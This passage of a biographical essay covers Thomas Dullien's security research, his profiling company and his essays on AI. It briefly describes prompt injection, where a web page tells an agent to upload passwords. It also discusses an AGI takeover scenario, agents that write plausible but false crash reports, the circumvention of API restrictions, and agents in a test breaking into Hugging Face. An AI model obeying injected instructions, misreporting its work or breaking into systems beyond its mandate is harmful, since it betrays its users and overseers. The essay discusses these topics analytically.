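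In his analysis, only two kinds of bit flip lead to a weird state. One creates two pairs with the same password, and the other creates a pair whose secret is zero. From either state, the server can only stay in the same kind of weird state or return to a sane one. The second attacker can get the same output by storing one of the duplicates under a password that neither side uses, or by sending zeros, to which the server always replies with zero.

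The last inequality in the preprint is wrong. Dullien assumes that an attacker with the flip sends n messages and succeeds with a probability above n/2^31, twice the permitted limit. The imitator succeeds just as often but may send n + 10,000 messages, so his limit is (n + 10,000)/2^32. The assumption contradicts this limit only if 2n is at least n + 10,000, which means n must be at least 10,000. Dullien instead adds the 10,000 to the attacker's chance of success, which nothing in the argument justifies. For shorter attacks, the imitation proves only the weaker limit (n + 10,000)/2^32. For nine messages this is about 1 in 429,000, far below the certain success against the linked list.

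The result also depends on the user never collecting the secret during the game. In the preprint's code, the flat-array server deletes a pair by setting the password to zero but leaves the secret in memory. If the user had already collected the secret, an attacker could flip the lowest bit of that zero, send the password 1 and receive the old secret. A real server would have to erase both the password and the secret.

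### What follows for mitigations

In the linked-list attack, the server makes only jumps that its programmer intended, so control-flow integrity, a mitigation that blocks all other jumps, would not have stopped it. Dullien suspects that attackers usually hijack the control flow because this lets them leave the awkward weird machine and program the ordinary processor, whose instructions they already know. If a mitigation prevents this, they can still do a lot of damage with the program's own transitions.

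He was also sceptical of adding more and more randomness to a program's memory. An attacker who returns to the same program gets a closely related weird machine each time and may find pieces of input that work whatever the random values are. Blocking one technique is like banning one idiom in a programming language, because the attacker only has to find a replacement once and can then reuse it. The preprint recommends mitigations that detect corruption and stop the program quickly.

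Choosing data structures that give an attacker little to exploit, such as the flat array, may be another kind of defence. The flat array can be slow, since the server may have to search all 5,000 slots for each message. The proof also covers only one flipped bit in a 45-line program, and Dullien thought it "supremely difficult" to make such statements about complex systems.

### Objections to the intended machine

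In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019) objected to Dullien's theory mainly because programmers rarely write down the machine they intend, and few think in states and transitions. They added that a state machine hides the language features and data structures that are supposed to keep a program safe, and that Dullien does not explain how to check a program against the machine its programmer intended.

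They use the source code as the reference instead. They define an attack on a compiled program as an exploit if no surrounding code written in the source language could produce the same behaviour. For example, the source of a database query might accept only a whole number as a user's ID, while the compiled version accepts any text. An attacker who enters "0 OR true" gets the whole table of users. This is an exploit because nobody can get that table from the source version.

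The change makes the definition more precise, because a programming language can have exact rules, unlike a programmer's intention. But it also classifies some cases oddly. Paykin and colleagues describe an attack that makes a C program print its hard-coded password. By their definition this is not an exploit, since the attacker could have written code that prints the same word. A program running out of memory can count as an exploit if the source language guarantees unlimited memory. The definition also excludes mistakes in the source, such as a forgotten password check, because the compiled program still behaves as the source specifies.

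Paykin and colleagues say that Dullien's framework, unlike theirs, treats the harmless use of undefined behaviour in C (operations for which the language sets no rules) as an exploit. That seems unfair, because although such a program may enter a weird state, his definition of exploitation also requires it to break a security property. His approach leaves more work to whoever specifies the intended machine, but it can cover any rule that person writes down.

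Recent work mostly uses the idea of weird machines without Dullien's definition. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, cite his paper but argue from Turing-completeness. They built a server that should release protected data only over strongly encrypted connections but checks the encryption only once, at the start. Their attacker connects with strong encryption, switches to a weaker kind and still gets the data. They also built a client that checks again at every read, and they declare both programs Turing-complete. The proof is doubtful because its memory is a small fixed record for each connection, while a Turing machine needs unlimited memory. Collins and colleagues also write that Turing-completeness "alone says nothing about correctness", which is a good reason to define exploits by the rule they break, as Dullien did.

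*Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) credits Bratus, Shapiro and colleagues with the formal concept. *Automated Exploit Chain Modeling and Analysis* (Wahl, White and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, models series of exploits as finite-state machines and does not cite Dullien. Dullien's paper has had a clearer use in teaching. Xu opened a graduate course on software security at the University of Waterloo with it (*Introduction*, 2022).

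### Why insecurity persists

After his sabbatical, Dullien gave a 2016 talk in Amsterdam proposing hardware that computes a fingerprint of all the code in a device, and a public ledger where the owner can check that the vendor vouches for exactly that code. By his Black Hat Asia keynote in 2017, he had come to think that the organisational and economic problems were harder than the technical ones.

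The keynote was about the market for security products. A company makes somebody responsible for security, but that person can't fix the flawed software the company runs on. He can buy products, though, which at least shows that he has acted. Dullien argued that most products therefore benefit the person who buys them without making the company more secure, and that this is enough to keep them selling.

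Later that year, at BSides Zurich, he criticised the habit of judging defences by a single attack. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to learn how a program manages its memory, 20 to get around its mitigations and 20 for the vulnerability itself. The next vulnerability in the same program may take only 20 days, because the attacker keeps the knowledge and tools from the first. Dullien said that the cost of developing exploits for one target falls almost continuously. His summary contains no measurements, and a vendor who redesigns the program can make some of the attacker's knowledge useless. Lower costs also don't necessarily mean lower prices. Dullien argued that if customers will pay almost anything for an exploit, its seller may even profit when prices rise.

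Dullien gave a keynote on complexity at the CyCon conference in Tallinn. He lists it under 2019, but links to a post about it that the security writer Bruce Schneier published in June 2018. Dullien argued that complexity has become cheaper than simplicity. A washing machine needs a controller with perhaps a few dozen states, but the cheapest way to get one may be to program a general-purpose chip to imitate it. As long as everything works, the owner sees only the simple controller. When something goes wrong, the chip's other capabilities tend to become exposed, and an attacker can use them. The talk restated the weird-machines paper in plain language and added an economic reason why the gap between the intended machine and the real one keeps growing.

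### Searching for similar functions

At Project Zero, Dullien also returned to comparing binaries. Vendors often copy library code into their own programs, where an old vulnerability can survive long after the library's developers have fixed it. BinDiff compares two programs, so an analyst looking for a vulnerable function across many programs needs something more like a search engine.

Dullien's FunctionSimSearch turns a function's control-flow graph into a short string of bits, so that similar functions get similar strings. One technique he used for this kind of search is SimHash, which assigns a fixed bit string to each feature of an object and takes the majority bit at each position. If three features have the strings 1011, 1001 and 0011, the result is 1011. If a compiler changes the third feature and its string becomes 0110, the result is still 1011. The search then looks for stored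 strings that differ in only a few positions, which is much faster than comparing graphs.

In this method a person decides which features count. Dullien worked with Yujia Li, Chenjie Gu, Oriol Vinyals and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, Google's AI company, to examine whether a neural network could learn the comparison from examples. *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (2019) describes two networks. One converts each graph separately into a list of numbers, which a computer can store and search quickly. The other matches the parts of two graphs before scoring their similarity, so it has to run again for every pair. The learned models were better than hand-engineered methods at recognising the same function in different binaries, and the second network was more accurate than the first.

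## optimyze, Elastic and work on AI, 2019 to 2026

Dullien left Google on the last day of 2018 and began work on optimyze in February 2019. In *The end of my Elastic/optimyze journey* (2024), the main source for the company's history, he wrote that he had wanted a company that suited his ecological, economic and technical interests.

He set out the reasoning in a 2019 talk to the FinOps Foundation, a group for people who manage cloud spending. For decades, people could speed up a slow program by buying a new computer. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years (Moore's law), and smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without overheating (Dennard scaling). By 2019 Dennard scaling had ended and Moore's law was slowing, so anyone who wanted more from the same hardware had to make the software less wasteful.

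The cloud made the waste easier to see. A company that rents servers by the hour can cut its bill straight away by using less processor time and switching some servers off, while one that owns its servers has already paid for them and saves little until it next buys hardware. Using fewer servers also saves energy, and Dullien described the business as a chance of "doing good while doing well".

### From consulting to a product

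Dullien and his co-founder, Sean Heelan, first offered to cut companies' computing bills in return for a share of the savings. The companies flexible enough to sign such a contract were too small to make it worthwhile. If a processor core costs $25 a month, a company with 100 cores pays $30,000 a year, and a 20 per cent saving leaves only $6,000 for the two sides to share. Companies with big enough bills couldn't work out how to handle the contract legally and in their accounts.

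After a few small jobs for friendly startups, the founders decided in late summer 2019 that the missing product was a continuous profiler, a tool that constantly samples running machines to show which code uses processor time. Google had long profiled its own data centres this way. Dullien and Heelan wanted a version that other companies could install across thousands of Linux machines without changing their programs, and that worked for many programming languages at once. They also saw that the data could be used by tools such as Facebook's BOLT, which makes a finished binary run faster by rearranging it according to which parts run most often.

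The team had a prototype by the end of the year and raised money over the winter. The first customers were running the profiler in production in late 2020. One database query was too slow, so the team spent the next few months rebuilding that part of the system. optimyze launched the product, Prodfiler, in August 2021.

### How the profiler works

Many profilers add measuring code to a program, which often slows it down. Prodfiler instead interrupts each processor core at regular intervals and records what the core is doing. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Before running one of these programs, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't.

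The profiler then works out how the core got there. If the core is copying memory, for example, the profiler finds which function called for the copy, and which function called that one. This information is on the call stack, where each function leaves the address to return to. But compilers often leave out the markers that separate one function's part of the stack from the next, so the profiler uses `.eh_frame`, a table that compilers put into binaries for handling errors. For each place in the code, the table gives the location of the return address on the stack.

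Languages such as Python need a further step. When a Python program runs, the processor is running the interpreter, a binary that carries out the program's instructions, so the ordinary call stack shows only the interpreter's own functions. The profiler has to find the interpreter's records in memory, read from them which Python functions are active, and combine these with the ordinary call stack. A sample might show a Python function `make_report` calling a text encoder written in C, which was copying memory when it was interrupted. To do this for several languages, the developers had to learn how each interpreter arranges its memory, which is close to reverse engineering.

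For compiled code, the profiler only has to record which file the code came from and the position within that file. A server later looks up the function name and line number. This keeps the work on the customer's machines small, and identical samples can be counted together.

If 1,000 cores are all fully busy and a function is on the call stack in 3 per cent of the samples, that function and everything it calls use about 30 cores. At $25 a month per core, this costs $9,000 a year, and making the function twice as fast would free about 15 cores. With 10,000 independent samples, the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point, so the true figure is probably between 27 and 33 cores. The profiler samples every core many times a second, so it collects that many samples almost at once. If the cores were busy only half the time, 3 per cent of the busy samples would mean 15 cores.

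The profile shows where the time goes, but a programmer still has to decide whether the work is necessary. Profiling the whole fleet reveals small amounts of processing time that add up across services. If a compression routine takes 1 per cent of the time in each of 50 services, hardly anyone would notice it by looking at a single service.

### Elastic

Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring data, agreed to buy optimyze in mid-October 2021, and the sale closed on 1 November. The first offers had arrived while optimyze was trying to raise more money, an attempt Dullien calls premature and "fumbled". He also blames himself for bad decisions in dealing with investors.

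The team spent two years moving the profiler to Elastic's own technology and relaunched it in autumn 2023. Dullien left on 31 January 2024, writing that he was "pretty spent" and would take an extended break. He planned to write, do some research, and perhaps advise or invest in startups. He thought the profiler was still ahead of its competitors, though he offered no comparison. Later that year, Elastic released the code for the part of the profiler that runs on customers' machines and donated it to OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common standards for monitoring software.

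### Machine learning against an adversary

Dullien had read a lot about machine learning during his sabbatical, and in 2017, while at Project Zero, he gave a keynote on it at the ZeroNights conference in Moscow. He first explained some of the methods behind recent successes, including the tree search used by game-playing programs. In the second half, he argued that security companies were using machine learning where it was least reliable.

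A machine learning system's measured accuracy only holds while new inputs resemble the examples it learned from. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of last year's malware. A malware author can buy the product, test each new version against it, and release the first one that gets through. The defender can't tell from the 99 per cent figure how long that will take. Dullien advised defenders to use machine learning where the inputs are stable and no adversary can change them at will. His own search for copied library code fits this rule fairly well, since a vendor who copies a library usually isn't trying to hide it.

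He recalls that the keynote was contentious among people who worked on such products, but he stands by it. In the products' defence, a classifier that attackers can beat can still be useful, because it forces them to spend time testing and changing their malware. A defender can also keep a second classifier out of the product and use it to notice when attackers have got past the first. zynamics proposed a similar use for fragments of signatures.

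In July 2024 he began a series of five posts on how neural networks work, starting with *Some experiments to help me understand Neural Nets better*. He wasn't convinced by people who said nobody could understand these networks, or by those who said they had found the neuron for dogs. He trained small networks to reproduce a greyscale picture. Each neuron computes max(ax + by + c, 0) for a point (x, y), and the graph of this function looks like a sheet of paper with one crease, flat on one side and sloping on the other. The network adds up many such sheets, and training moves the creases until the sum resembles the picture.

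Ten straight creases divide the picture into at most 56 pieces, and 500 creases into at most 125,251. Within each piece, the brightness changes at a constant rate. Dullien trained a network with 500 neurons on a picture of a circle and was surprised that the creases bunched together and the circle's edge stayed blurred. He later found that a few other researchers had described the same view and called it the "polytope lens".

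### Doubts about a sudden catastrophe

Six days after the first of these posts, Dullien published *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024). In it he recalls tweets from 2014, 2016 and 2017 in which he compared the belief in an exponential speed-up of all technology to a messianic religion. The post is a reply to a 2023 podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the forum LessWrong and a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In the scenario Dullien takes from the interview, people build an AI that makes better decisions than any human and set it to improve itself. It gains an enormous technological lead, comes into conflict with humanity, and persuades people to do the physical work of making something that kills everyone. Dullien calls this "a fun work of fiction" and mainly disputes how fast it could happen.

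His main objection is that nobody can invent new technology by thinking alone. Much practical knowledge was never written down, and some of what people did write is misleading. For example, he and another mathematician tried to make a biased coin, which is common in textbooks, with pliers and tape, and found it very hard to get even a reliable 52 to 48. He assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document from the big chipmakers, and notes that China still can't make the most advanced chips. Experiments also take time. A wafer of chips takes five to eight weeks or more, however clever its designer is.

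Programs learned to play Go so well because the rules are fixed and known, and because a computer can easily play millions of games. In the physical world, the rules have to be discovered and each test takes resources. War is harder still, because the opponent adapts and every move carries risk. Dullien concludes that a conflict with an AI would not be brief and would give people several chances to notice and respond. To show that intelligence isn't enough, he asks how quickly a sperm whale with a keyboard, e-mail and all of humanity's written knowledge could kill everyone.

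These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligent AI could go from a plan to a new weapon in days, but weaker reasons to doubt the danger itself. The scenario already includes people who do the physical work, and they could run the experiments too. Even if the conflict lasts years, people may not win it. The whale comparison assumes that a bigger brain means greater intelligence, but few people who expect superintelligent AI believe it's that simple.

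He also argued that a system trained to predict the next word can't get past a scientific revolution, because it imitates the language of the old theory. As evidence, he wrote that no current model could produce a text in which every pair of neighbouring words was rare or absent in its training data. Of his arguments, this one has held up worst, because developers no longer train models only to imitate existing text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this change in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that results from mid-2023 on training models to reason convinced him he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", and that models trained this way now carry out research projects. He calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

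### Language models as functions

In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), Dullien objected to describing large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text, in human terms. He thinks they are extremely useful and may change the world as much as electricity did. But he is baffled when intelligent people discuss the models' "values" or ask whether they might "wake up", which to him is like asking the same about a weather simulation.

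He describes an LLM as a function. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space, so a text is a path through that space. If the model can take in the last c words, and the random choices are fixed in advance, it is a mapping

(ℝⁿ)ᶜ → (ℝⁿ)ᶜ,

which takes one stretch of path and produces the next, one step further on. He compares it to the game Snake, in which the front moves forward and the tail disappears.

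In these terms, making a model safe means limiting the probability that it generates an undesirable sequence. Anyone with access to the model can calculate the probability of a single sequence. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the sequence has a probability of 0.001. The total probability of all undesirable sequences is far harder to calculate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^500 sequences of 100 words, and nobody can state exactly which of them are undesirable. People can only give examples, which developers use to push the model away from similar text.

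His weird-machines paper took the same approach, defining security as a limit on an attacker's chance of success. The difficulty is also the same, since someone has to write down what the system should never do. A command that deletes a folder can be correct on one computer and disastrous on another, so a list of forbidden sequences would not be enough. The limit also depends on who writes the prompt. As Dullien points out, a person can choose a prompt that makes a given bad output as likely as possible, for example by asking the model to repeat it.

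Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, agrees that LLMs predict sequences and that human brains are far more complex. But he points out that companies train chat models to respond as a helpful person would, which gives each model a fairly consistent personality. Calling OpenAI's 4o more "obsequious" than its o3 describes a real difference briefly and accurately. Most people talk about television characters in the same way without believing that they exist. He also argues on moral grounds that it is safer to err on the side of empathy, because people have often wrongly denied that animals and other groups of humans have feelings.

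Goedecke's first argument, that human terms let people predict what a model will do in a situation nobody has tested, is the stronger one. A formula for the probability of a sequence gives them little help with that. An older argument is that a machine can be dangerous whether or not human terms apply to it. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of a submarine, which can fire a nuclear missile even if someone proves from the plans that nothing in its engine swims. Dullien wouldn't dispute this. He wrote that "literally anything can happen" if people connect a random sequence generator to a computer's command line, but he objected to them then talking as if their dice were conspiring against them.

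### Working with coding agents

In July 2025, Dullien compared several coding assistants in the last post of his neural network series. In December, in *Ask your LLM for receipts*, he described a "small toy project/experiment" to find out how well he could equip Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse crashes in a C++ program and sort them by cause and importance.

An LLM can easily write a convincing but wrong explanation of a crash, so the "receipts" in the title matter. RAPTOR, an open-source security toolkit that Dullien helped develop, shows how an analyst can demand them. One agent proposes a cause and another checks the report. According to the toolkit's documentation on *crash analysis*, the report must contain at least five memory addresses and at least three sections of output from rr, a tool that records a program's run and replays it exactly. The checking agent also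 looks for incomplete steps and certain suspicious phrases. If anything is missing, it rejects the report and lists what the first agent has to correct.

Suppose a program crashes because it uses a piece of memory after releasing it. A useful report would show the same address when the program reserved the memory, when it released it, and when it crashed. Anyone can replay the run and compare the addresses. The counts are only a first filter, because an agent could supply five genuine addresses and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

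In March 2026 Dullien published *Slightly safer vibecoding by adopting old hacker habits*. Vibecoding means having an AI agent write software from requests in ordinary language. Worries about two kinds of attack prompted the post. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in a package that many programmers download. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page telling it to upload the user's passwords. An old precaution against both is to work on a separate machine that has no passwords or private files.

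Such a machine limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't make the finished program safer. Koul (2026) warns in *The VibeSec Reckoning* that agents tend to take the easiest route and often recommend insecure settings. The program will still have those settings when its owner moves it to a public server. Koul recommends giving the agent written security guidance and starting from templates that are secure by default.

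### Who may learn from a model's answers

In June 2026 Dullien wrote about the economics of training AI models. He said that developers had run out of new human text and that most of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning. In this method, a developer gives the model a problem it can only occasionally solve, runs it many times, and trains it on the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning weakens his 2024 argument about imitation, since the model learns from solutions that no human wrote. But it works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in Go, so his point about slow physical experiments still holds.

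The developer who goes first needs the most attempts to collect solutions for training. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce ten solutions. Suppose training raises the rate to 50 per cent and the developer sells access to the improved model. A competitor can then get ten solutions from about 20 attempts and train its own model on them.

AI companies call this a "distillation attack", and Dullien rejects both words. To him, distillation means training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word, which requires access to the larger model's internals. He argues that a provider owns no copyright in its model's answers and can forbid customers to train competing models only by contract, closing their accounts if they do. He also sees no way to stop the answers from spreading. In his example, a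 testing service records how well various models solve its problems and later publishes the correct solutions. Other developers then train on these solutions along with the rest of the internet. He finds it odd that companies that trained their own models on pirated books express moral outrage.

His narrow definition is historically reasonable, but others without a model to sell also use the wider one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses "distillation" for training small models on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) criticised the companies' wording on the same day as Dullien's post, but for a different reason. He wrote that they say "distillation", a general training technique, when the specific problem is "jailbreaking the API", or getting around the restrictions on the interface customers use to access a model. This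 is the best answer to Dullien, because a company can accept that anyone may learn from published answers and still object when a competitor gets around its restrictions to obtain what it has chosen to withhold.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Competitors with so much less to spend have a strong reason to look for cheaper methods.

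### The move to OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. The incident showed that AI agents can already break into another organisation's systems without any new physical technology, though it was far from the sudden extinction that Dullien had argued against in 2024.

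According to the August report of his move, Dullien planned to start at OpenAI on 10 August and work on cybersecurity and efficiency. The report does not establish whether he started or what he has worked on since.
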